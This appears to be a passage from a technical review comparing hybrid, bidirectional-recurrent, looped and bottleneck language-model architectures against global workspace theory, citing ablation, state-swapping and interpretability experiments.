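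However, Jamba still found the statement almost every time with only about 15% of its attention heads. With those heads, it lost six points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with about 42 points without any attention. On GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, its score fell by only 6.6 points without any attention. Michalak and Abreu conclude that the two kinds of layer work as specialised modules, not as an integrated system, and that only attention can retrieve. But *The Key Handoff* (2026) found that a recurrent layer after the last attention layer can sometimes retrieve a fact from its own state.

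Switching off a layer also removes its processing within the current part of the text. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, avoided this by blocking a route only at the boundary between a passage and the question about it. They blocked attention by giving every position before the boundary a score of minus infinity, and recurrence by resetting the states to zero at the boundary. All the layers still worked normally on either side. The table shows Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on six question-answering datasets, before and after fine-tuning (extra training on similar questions).

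| | Both routes | Attention only | Recurrence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |

Attention carries much more of the information needed to answer these questions. But before fine-tuning, the two single-route scores add up to only 25.3%, so the model answered at least 4.9% of the questions only when both routes were open. Attention alone preserved 63% of the full accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the passage and 46% when it did not, so the recurrent states seem to matter more when the model has to infer the answer.

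The recurrent route is weak partly because of training. Lee and colleagues added a training exercise in which the model could access earlier text only through its recurrent states. This raised average accuracy by 3.9 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points in a Nemotron hybrid, compared with ordinary fine-tuning that used the same amount of computation. Blocking a route in a trained model therefore shows how much the model uses it, which may be less than the route could carry.

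### Facts in the cache, instructions in the state

The two routes also carry different kinds of content. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tests this in Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B by processing a context, keeping only the cache or only the recurrent states, and then asking a question. With only the cache, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a small dictionary or list. With only the states, they never found the right item. When the context instead specified the language of the answer, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy with only the states and about 1% with only the cache.

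In one example, the context was an instruction to answer only in French. With only the cache, the model correctly named French as the required language but answered a greeting in English. With only the states, it greeted the user in French.

Clearing one route creates a combination the model never encountered in training, which could itself cause failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the states from another, each context having its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the model answered with the value from the first context in the language specified in the second. Both routes were intact, so damage can't explain why the value and the language came from different contexts.

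The states hold some information about individual words, but without clear boundaries between the words. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the states tended to identify "sleep" as one of the listed words. They also accepted "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the cache, the models rejected both.

In global workspace theory, content that enters the workspace becomes available for report and for the control of behaviour at the same time. In these hybrids, the instruction to use French is available for report through one route and controls behaviour through the other. This counts against treating everything that crosses the cut as a single store. The residual stream could still be a hybrid's single workspace, since the outputs of both routes arrive there at each position, but the stream at one position does not last until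 the next.

The recurrent layers matter more for predicting ordinary text than the retrieval tests suggest. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026), removing all the attention layers from Qwen3.5-0.8B raised its perplexity from 7.6 to 625, while removing all the recurrent layers instead raised it to 268,337. That comparison is uneven because Qwen has 18 recurrent layers and only six attention layers, and removing 18 layers at random did even more damage. Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer test because each of its 36 blocks has both an attention part and a recurrent part. Its perplexity rose from 5.6 to 17.7 without attention and to 295 without the recurrent part.

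### How the two routes cooperate

The recurrent layers in hybrids contribute even to retrieval. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one value. In Qwen3.5-9B, one attention layer begins the lookup, and the three recurrent layers just before it determine which entry it looks for.

To show this, Zeng and colleagues used two prompts with the same dictionary and different questions. Just before the last token, they copied the states of those three layers from the first prompt into the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases, although the cache still held the second prompt's question. Copying the states of other recurrent layers had no effect. Neither did replacing the three layers' input at the last token, so the answer depended on what those layers had already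 stored in their states.

Removing the three layers left accuracy at 100% on the same prompts because later attention layers made up for the loss, so accuracy alone would have hidden the three layers' role. The first lookup layer's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06.

In the Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, a single group of recurrent layers directs three attention layers, which comes closer to one piece of content steering several parts of a system. In the versions with 27 and 35 billion parameters, no single group can redirect the answer. Zeng and colleagues had to change several groups together, which redirected it in 98% and 75% of cases. At least on this task, control over retrieval is therefore more spread out in the larger models.

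### Two scans in opposite directions

A recurrent layer normally processes a sequence in one direction. In 2024, several designs added a second scan that runs backwards. Vision Mamba used two scans for images, which it treats as sequences of patches, and Caduceus used them for DNA, where the bases on either side of a position can matter. Hydra is a more general design that handles the current token separately, so the two scans do not both count it.

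The one-number example from the state-space section shows how this works. The forward scan is unchanged. The backward scan uses the same amounts and the same shares of the old state, plus a share of 0.5 for "The", which had no earlier state to keep in the forward scan. At "man", for example, the backward state is 0.9 × 5.4 + 2 = 6.86. The last column adds the two states and subtracts the word's own contribution once.

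| Word | Amount added | Forward state | Backward state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 10 | 10 | 15.09 | 15.09 |
| old | 4 | 13 | 10.17 | 19.17 |
| man | 2 | 13.7 | 6.86 | 18.56 |
| the | 5 | 6.37 | 5.4 | 6.77 |
| boats | 4 | 7.185 | 4 | 7.185 |

The output at "man" now depends on all five words, as it would in an encoder layer. But much less information crosses the cut between "man" and the second "the". The forward scan passes a single number, 13.7, to the right, and the backward scan passes another, 5.4, to the left. In a real layer, each would be a list of N numbers per channel, whereas full attention lets every position on one side read every position on the other.

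Within the layer, the two scans never affect each other. If "boats" added 14 instead of 4, the backward state at "man" would rise from 6.86 to 7.76, but the forward state there would still be 13.7. The layer combines the two states only when it computes the output at each position. A single layer therefore has two stores, each summarising a different part of the text.

A second layer can connect the forward and backward scans. Suppose the first layer's output at "man" combines "The old" from the left with "the boats" from the right, and represents "man" as a verb. In the second layer, the backward scan can carry that result to "old" and the forward scan can carry it to "boats", so both hold information that neither could have worked out alone. The two scans could come to act as one store, but the design does not require it. A researcher could test whether they do by changing the representation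 of "man" from a verb to a noun in one scan and checking whether the other scan changes to match in the next layer.

With the second scan, the model also loses its continuity. A one-way model can add a word by updating its states once. In a two-way model, a new last word changes the backward state at every earlier position. The forward states in the first layer stay valid, but those in higher layers change too, because their inputs include results from the backward scan. The model therefore has to process the whole text again, as an encoder does.

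*Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* proposes a compromise that uses a cache for the text to the left and a compressed summary for the text to the right. The two directions therefore have different kinds of stores, as well as different contents in them.

### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times at each position before it outputs a word, so a result from the last layer can return to the first without the model generating any text. This adds recurrence over depth, but no recurrent state passes from one word to the next, and the causal mask still applies.

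In the paper that supplied the Qwen3.6-27B figures, Wang and Reid examined two such models to see whether the workspace-like content that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude also forms when a model gets its depth by repeating the same layers.

| | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers that repeat | all 48 | 4, with 2 before and 2 after |
| Number of runs | 4 | 16 |
| Layer steps in total | 192 | 68 |
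| Training | predicts the next word after every run | predicts the next word only at the end |
| Access to the input | at the start | again at every run |

To fit the Jacobian lens, Wang and Reid treated each run of a layer as a separate layer. A lens aimed at the final layer then failed in both models. In Ouro, it showed mostly punctuation in the first three runs. When they aimed a separate lens at the end of each run, meaningful words appeared from the second run on. In Huginn, each lens worked only over the one or two runs before its target, so they needed a series of lenses to cover the whole depth.

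With these lenses, the researchers could read content in both models, and editing that content changed the output. One prompt was about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". In Ouro's first run, the lens showed "boots" and "footwear". In the second, it showed "Italy", which stayed readable in the third and fourth.

But Ouro does not simply carry "Italy" from one run to the next. Wang and Reid mapped the representation from one run into the next, using the average effect of the first on the second. "Italy" was no longer recognisable after the mapping, although the next run had its own representation of it. They think Ouro turns its results into a word prediction at the end of each run, because its training rewards that, and then works out the concept again. The failed mapping is weak evidence for this, since the information could cross in a form that an average linear map misses.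 Stronger evidence comes from 192 trials in which Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another, such as one country with another, and counted how often the answer changed to match.

| Runs edited in Ouro | Right new answer |
|---|---|
| Second only | 21% |
| Third only | 29% |
| Fourth only | 25% |
| Second to fourth | 38% |

When an edit to only the second run failed, the new answer had typically reached seventh place by the end of that run. By the end of the fourth, it had dropped to 44th and the original answer was back in first place. The later runs had evidently restored the original answer from the rest of the text. Edits to the fourth run failed because the original answer was already too well established.

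Ouro can repair its content only to a limited extent. Removing one concept's direction in the second run changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing the ten directions that best described the vector left only 6 of the 42 correct.

Huginn looks more like a system that holds a content over time, because it recomputes the content at every run. In a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third run and stayed readable through all sixteen. Wang and Reid tested whether the model was storing the answer by replacing the input it receives at every run with one from a slightly different prompt. The final answer switched to match the new input in all 30 tests, even when they made the change as late as the twelfth run. The old answer faded within about two runs, so the model's own memory lasted about that long. When they instead cut off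 the input about halfway through, the readable answer collapsed within a single run.

Edits to Huginn also worked only near the end. Editing the last stretch of runs had the same effect as editing the last three stretches together, while editing only the second-to-last stretch produced the right new answer in 3% of trials. Even the best edits succeeded in 13% of trials, but Huginn could answer only 44% of the original questions, so there were fewer answers to redirect.

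The models also differed in what they could report. When Wang and Reid replaced a word the model was about to output, the new word reached the top five predictions 98% of the time in Huginn and 80% in Ouro. When they injected a word unrelated to the task, Ouro identified it in 31% of trials and Huginn in none of 97. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its training at the end of every run. With only one model of each type, they could not separate the effect of this training from that of other differences in training and design.

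### Reach, carriers and continuity

| | Reach | Carriers | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | later positions only | a state in each recurrent layer and a cache in each attention layer | states and cache both last as the text grows |
| Two-way recurrence | every position | two states in each layer | a new word forces another pass over the text |
| Looped transformer | later positions only, but late results return to early layers | a residual stream at each position, plus the cache | content recurs from run to run, largely because the model recomputes it |

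These properties can occur separately, which a comparison limited to decoders, encoders and state-space models can obscure. A two-way recurrent layer reaches every position through two stores that do not interact, so it has full reach without a single carrier. A hybrid's states and cache both persist, yet Afendulev and colleagues could replace one without disrupting the other's contribution to the answer. In Huginn, "Tokyo" stayed readable for fourteen runs without lasting storage. Readings at successive moments therefore cannot establish continuity unless researchers also change or remove the source from which the model could rebuild the content.

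## What the theory demands: recurrence, a bottleneck or broadcast

According to global workspace theory, a content stays in the brain's workspace because circuits keep exciting one another. Language models can keep a content available in other ways. Huginn recomputed "Tokyo" on every run, and a decoder can retrieve an earlier result from its cache. Whether these substitutes are good enough, and how the designs rank, depends on whether one considers recurrence, a bottleneck or broadcast essential to the theory.

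### Recurrence and what can stand in for it

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache treat the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference between Claude and a brain. Loops within the cortex, and between the cortex and the thalamus, keep the brain's workspace active. A transformer passes information forwards through its layers and does nothing until input arrives. It therefore has no counterpart to the brain's spontaneous activity at rest, whose patterns change in sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury.

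They name two features that may partly make up for this. Claude's layers work in sequence, for instance in mental arithmetic, so depth could serve the role that time does in the brain. Claude's words also return to it as input while it writes, forming a loop. When Claude was simply asked to talk to itself, it produced a stream of words, and removing the J-space disrupted that stream.

An experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe suggests that layers act as successive moments. Claude read a passage that implied a concept without naming it. For France, the passage mentioned croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. Claude was then told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to say the word under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier ones barely affected Claude's ability to name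 France, but Claude then said "France" about five times as often when told to name a different country. Claude apparently needs the concept early in a pass to suppress it later.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that a network without loops can imitate a recurrent one for as many steps as it has layers. Suppose a loop doubles a number and adds 1. Starting from 3, it gives 7, 15 and 31, and three layers that each apply the same rule give the same results. The layers could also apply three different rules, so the stack can do everything the loop can do in three steps, and more. A fourth step would give 63, but the stack has no fourth layer to compute it. A decoder that needs more steps than it has layers must write a word and read it back. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as processing of unlimited serial depth with a narrow channel at regular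 intervals.

Gurnee and colleagues use the same argument against recurrent processing theory, a rival theory which holds that a single forward sweep is never conscious, however far it travels. The main evidence for that theory is that conscious perception takes longer than one sweep. The number of consecutive steps may therefore be what matters, and the brain, with its fixed anatomy, can increase that number only by looping. They admit that they do not know whether the difference affects any of workspace theory's functional predictions.

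The argument is stronger for working something out than for holding on to it. A loop can keep a content for as long as a task requires, but a stack of layers can keep it only until the last layer. After that, a decoder depends on attention to retrieve it from the cache. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to "activity-silent" working memory, the proposal that the brain can store an item in temporary changes to its synapses and reactivate it on cue. If the brain does this too, the lack of sustained activity counts less against decoders. But a silent item is not being broadcast, so the comparison implies that the cache is a memory outside the workspace, from which items can be brought into it.

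### Whether Mamba has the right kind of recurrence

A state-space model looks like the natural choice for anyone who requires recurrence, but Mamba's loops differ from the brain's in several respects.

In the brain, later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones, but in Mamba, as in a decoder, results from higher layers can reach lower ones only through a word that the model generates. The loop inside each Mamba layer does not meet the broadcast condition, which requires information to return to the processes that handle input. Looped transformers send results back to earlier layers, and diffusion models send back at least a draft of the text.

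Mamba's recurrence also lacks the self-amplification that produces ignition. The table compares two invented loops that each receive one input and then run by themselves. At each step, the fading loop multiplies its content h by 0.9, as a Mamba layer might, and the amplifying loop replaces h with 3h² − 2h³.

| Step | Fading, weak input | Fading, strong input | Amplifying, weak input | Amplifying, strong input |
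|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In the fading loop, the strong content stays 1.5 times as strong as the weak content as both fade away. In the amplifying loop, content below 0.5 dies out, while content above 0.5 grows to full strength and stays there. The gradual transitions that Wang and Reid measured in the states of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 are what one would expect from fading loops. A whole Mamba model can still behave more abruptly, because its layers apply non-linear functions to what they read from their states.

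Mamba also lacks the autonomy that Dehaene and Naccache find missing in Claude. Its state changes only when a token arrives, so without outside input it can continue only by taking its own output as input, as a decoder does.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection to transformers, that they reset between passes and keep no integrated state beyond the text they have written. This seems to overlook the key-value cache, although the paper later mentions that attention can recall stored representations. A weaker version of the objection holds, because the cache adds no information beyond the text. But the same is true of Mamba's state, so the objection gives no reason to prefer either design.

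Chandaria and colleagues also distinguish two readings of workspace theory. On a computational reading, any system that runs the right algorithm qualifies, and depth can replace recurrence. On a causal reading, the system's physical parts have to constrain one another in real time, so a network without loops does not qualify even if it computes the same result. Architecture is less informative on the causal reading, because the same Mamba model has different physical feedback when it generates text than when it processes a prompt in parallel. Comparing designs by function therefore requires the computational reading.

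*The Ignition Index* (2026) scores how strongly models show ignition, and concludes that broadcast through attention is the dominant factor, ahead of recurrence. Ordinary transformers averaged 130.0, while the looped transformer Huginn reached 234.8 across its repeated runs, about 81% more. The paper reports a larger gap, 89%, between transformers and state-space models.

That is weak evidence for the conclusion, because the two gaps are nearly the same size and the paper measured Huginn over runs instead of layers. Wang and Reid's results suggest the opposite, since transitions in the residual streams of Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 were more sudden than those in Pythia's. For now, the ranking seems to depend on how one measures ignition.

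### Networks with a built-in bottleneck

People who consider a bottleneck essential object to transformers for a different reason. Chandaria and colleagues note that attention computes all its weights in parallel, so contents never have to compete for a scarce resource. They accept that the J-space findings qualify this. Claude's design does not force it to keep only a few words in the J-space at each position, but training produced a limit of that kind. A model can therefore learn a bottleneck that is not visible from its architecture alone.

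Several groups have built networks around one small shared store, and these networks are a useful standard of comparison. In a design that Anirudh Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2021, the parts of a network compete to write to a few slots that all of them then read, so they exchange information through the slots rather than directly. In some versions, however, the parts are positions in a text or patches of an image, which all do the same kind of job, so the network has a bottleneck and broadcast but few specialized parts to coordinate.

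DeepMind's Perceiver, also from 2021, places a small, fixed set of vectors between a large input and the output. These vectors read the input through attention and exchange information. In versions that read the input several times, what the vectors read next depends on their current contents, as the selection condition requires. Juliani and colleagues argued in 2022 that the Perceiver is a functional global workspace by their own criteria. The four-condition checklist is harder to satisfy, because the fixed set sends nothing back to the vectors that represent the input.

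Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, put a store inside each layer of an encoder. The layer first uses the text to retrieve m concepts from a trained memory. Each concept then attends to the whole text, which gives one row of the store:

rᵢ = sᵢ₀ cᵢ + Σ sᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all positions j

Here cᵢ is the retrieved concept, vⱼ is the value at position j, and the weights s sum to one. Every position then reads all m rows and the values at nearby positions. Because m is fixed, the store stays the same size however long the text is.

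Suppose a text has 8,000 tokens, the store has 64 rows and each position reads 128 neighbours. Full attention would compute 64 million scores per head. Filling the store takes about 0.5 million scores, and reading the store and the neighbours takes about 1.5 million. Jahshan and colleagues report speedups of up to 14.8 times, with accuracy that matches or exceeds strong baselines on language, images and speech.

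This design comes much closer to a single shared store than an ordinary encoder, but it has two weaknesses as a workspace. First, each layer builds its store afresh from the current text vectors, so only what the positions carry passes to the next layer. Second, information can bypass the store by moving along the text in short steps between neighbouring positions, and good accuracy is not enough to tell which route a trained model uses.

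### Testing whether the store does the work

He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, developed a test for this problem. Their main model, AFGW, has 6.9 million parameters and four modules that can exchange information only through a shared store. In each of four rounds, every module writes a message, the messages compete, and all the modules receive the same weighted mixture. One module has information about who is holding each object, and another has information about where each person is. The model needs both to answer "Where is the football?"

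A correct answer does not show what each module did. The first module might send the holder's name, which the second uses to look up the answer in its own memory, or it might send the answer itself, which the second only passes on. Only the first arrangement fits workspace theory, which requires the receiving process to use the content.

He and Wu separate the two by swapping a message between texts. In the first text, Jeff is holding the football in the room, and Bill is at the hospital. In the second, Bill is holding it in the kitchen. They run the model on the first text but replace the first module's message with the one it produced for the second. If the second module ignores the message, it answers "room". If it passes on a finished answer from the message, it answers "kitchen". If it takes the name "Bill" from the message and uses it to retrieve Bill's location from its own memory,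 it answers "hospital", which is wrong for both texts.

AFGW gave this combined answer in 97% of cases with the swap and 0.4% without it. The table compares AFGW with other networks that He and Wu trained.

| Network | Effect of silencing the store | Result of the swap |
|---|---|---|
| AFGW, four models | accuracy on two-fact questions falls by 69–78 points | combined answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases |
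| Trained on data that favours passing answers on | fails | other text's answer in 511 of 512 |
| Same design, ordinary data | fails | combined answer in 512 of 512 |
| One module reads every record, two models | 2,017 of 2,048 answers still correct | no answer changes |
| A second route between modules, two models | 22 and 6 of 512 answers lost | 76 and 134 answers become the combined one |

Silencing the store would, on its own, have given the wrong impression of several of these networks. The network that passes answers on and the one that combines facts have the same architecture and differ only in their training data. Both fail without their store, although their receiving modules do different work. In the network with a second route, silencing the store does little damage, even though the modules use its contents. When one module could read every record, the model had a competitive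 broadcast but hardly used it.

He and Wu also tested how the message takes effect. When they kept the swapped message but restored the receiving module's original memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Installing only the altered queries, without the swapped message, reproduced the effect of the swap equally often. The message therefore works by changing what the receiver looks up. In a variant with three receivers, which stored people's locations, colours and access rights, one swapped message made all three give their own combined answers in 84% of cases.

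However, a store can pass the test without being a workspace. Networks still passed when He and Wu removed the competition by giving every message equal weight, and when the modules sent messages directly to one another. Passing shows that one part of a system uses what another part provides, but not that the system has a bottleneck.

It also works on an ordinary decoder. He and Wu had Qwen2.5-1.5B write a name and later look it up in a table of codes. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 of 128, and both query tests succeeded in 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed. Content at one position can therefore change what a later position retrieves, which is part of what a defender of one moving workspace needs to show. But the name was a word the model had written, and He and Wu did not test whether several later positions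 could each use it differently.

The same standard helps distinguish between two experiments on hybrids. Zeng and colleagues copied recurrent states between two prompts with the same dictionary, so passing on the first prompt's answer and looking it up again would have produced the same word. In Afendulev and colleagues' test, the dictionary and language both differed between contexts, so the model's mixed answers must have combined the two contexts.

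### Broadcast without modules

Broadcast is hard to define in a system without clear modules. In the traditional theory, every computation takes place inside a module that receives the workspace's contents, even if the workspace does not affect that computation directly. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long point out that a language model may consist of many circuits that vary in how sophisticated and how connected they are. Some of these circuits would neither receive a workspace's contents nor belong to a module that did.

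Gurnee and colleagues use a looser measure: how widely a representation can influence later parts of the network. J-space directions stand out from others by this measure. Butlin and his co-authors reply that the Jacobian lens selects directions for their influence on the output, so we should expect them to also have large effects inside the model, even if each direction worked in its own way. The three-receiver test from He and Wu avoids this difficulty because it checks whether different processes combine the same content with information they already hold. Researchers must know what information each receiver holds to use the test, which is easy in a small artificial model and much harder in Claude.

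### Location or integration

Each position in a transformer has its own residual stream, so a transformer processing a thousand tokens might seem to have a thousand workspaces. One could make a similar argument about Mamba, because each of its layers has a separate state.

Counting places is a poor test, though, because the brain's workspace is spread out too. Dehaene and Naccache describe it as a network of long-fibred neurons distributed over much of the cortex and densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal areas. The J-space, by contrast, is spread over ordinary units that also carry other content, but Dehaene and Naccache regard that difference as largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously. They also wonder whether a suitably partitioned model could host two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient.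 Split-brain surgery cuts the connections between the hemispheres but leaves them in place, so a workspace divides when its parts lose their connections.

Butlin and his co-authors' test for a unified stream is better because it is based on mutual influence and shared mechanisms instead of location. Chandaria and colleagues cite one encouraging result for transformers, by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues. In the middle layers of trained models, groups of attention heads carry information that cannot be reduced to what each head contributes separately. Untrained models lack this pattern, and disabling these groups does disproportionate damage. This is evidence of integration among the parts of a network, but not specifically among positions in a text.

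How much mutual influence to require depends on what the carriers are. Two brain areas active at the same time should be able to affect each other if they belong to one workspace, but this can't be required of successive moments of thought, because a later moment cannot change an earlier one. An encoder's positions meet the two-way requirement in principle, since each can affect any other and be affected in return a layer or two later. A decoder's positions do not, so they can form a single workspace only if they count as moments. Mamba's positions can also count as moments, but its layer states exist at the same time at every token, and influence passes only from lower layers to higher ones.

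It is unclear from global workspace theory whether a model should be treated as having a separate workspace in each forward pass or one that extends across tokens. Butlin et al. leave open a parallel question about experience, which is whether each pass would be conscious separately or whether a single stream of experience would extend across tokens. If each pass has its own workspace, nothing needs to last from one token to the next, and an encoder that runs only once is as eligible as a decoder or a state-space model. If the workspace extends across tokens, a single-pass encoder has no later step to extend it to, and the decoder's cache and the state-space model's recurrent state matter because they connect one step to the next.
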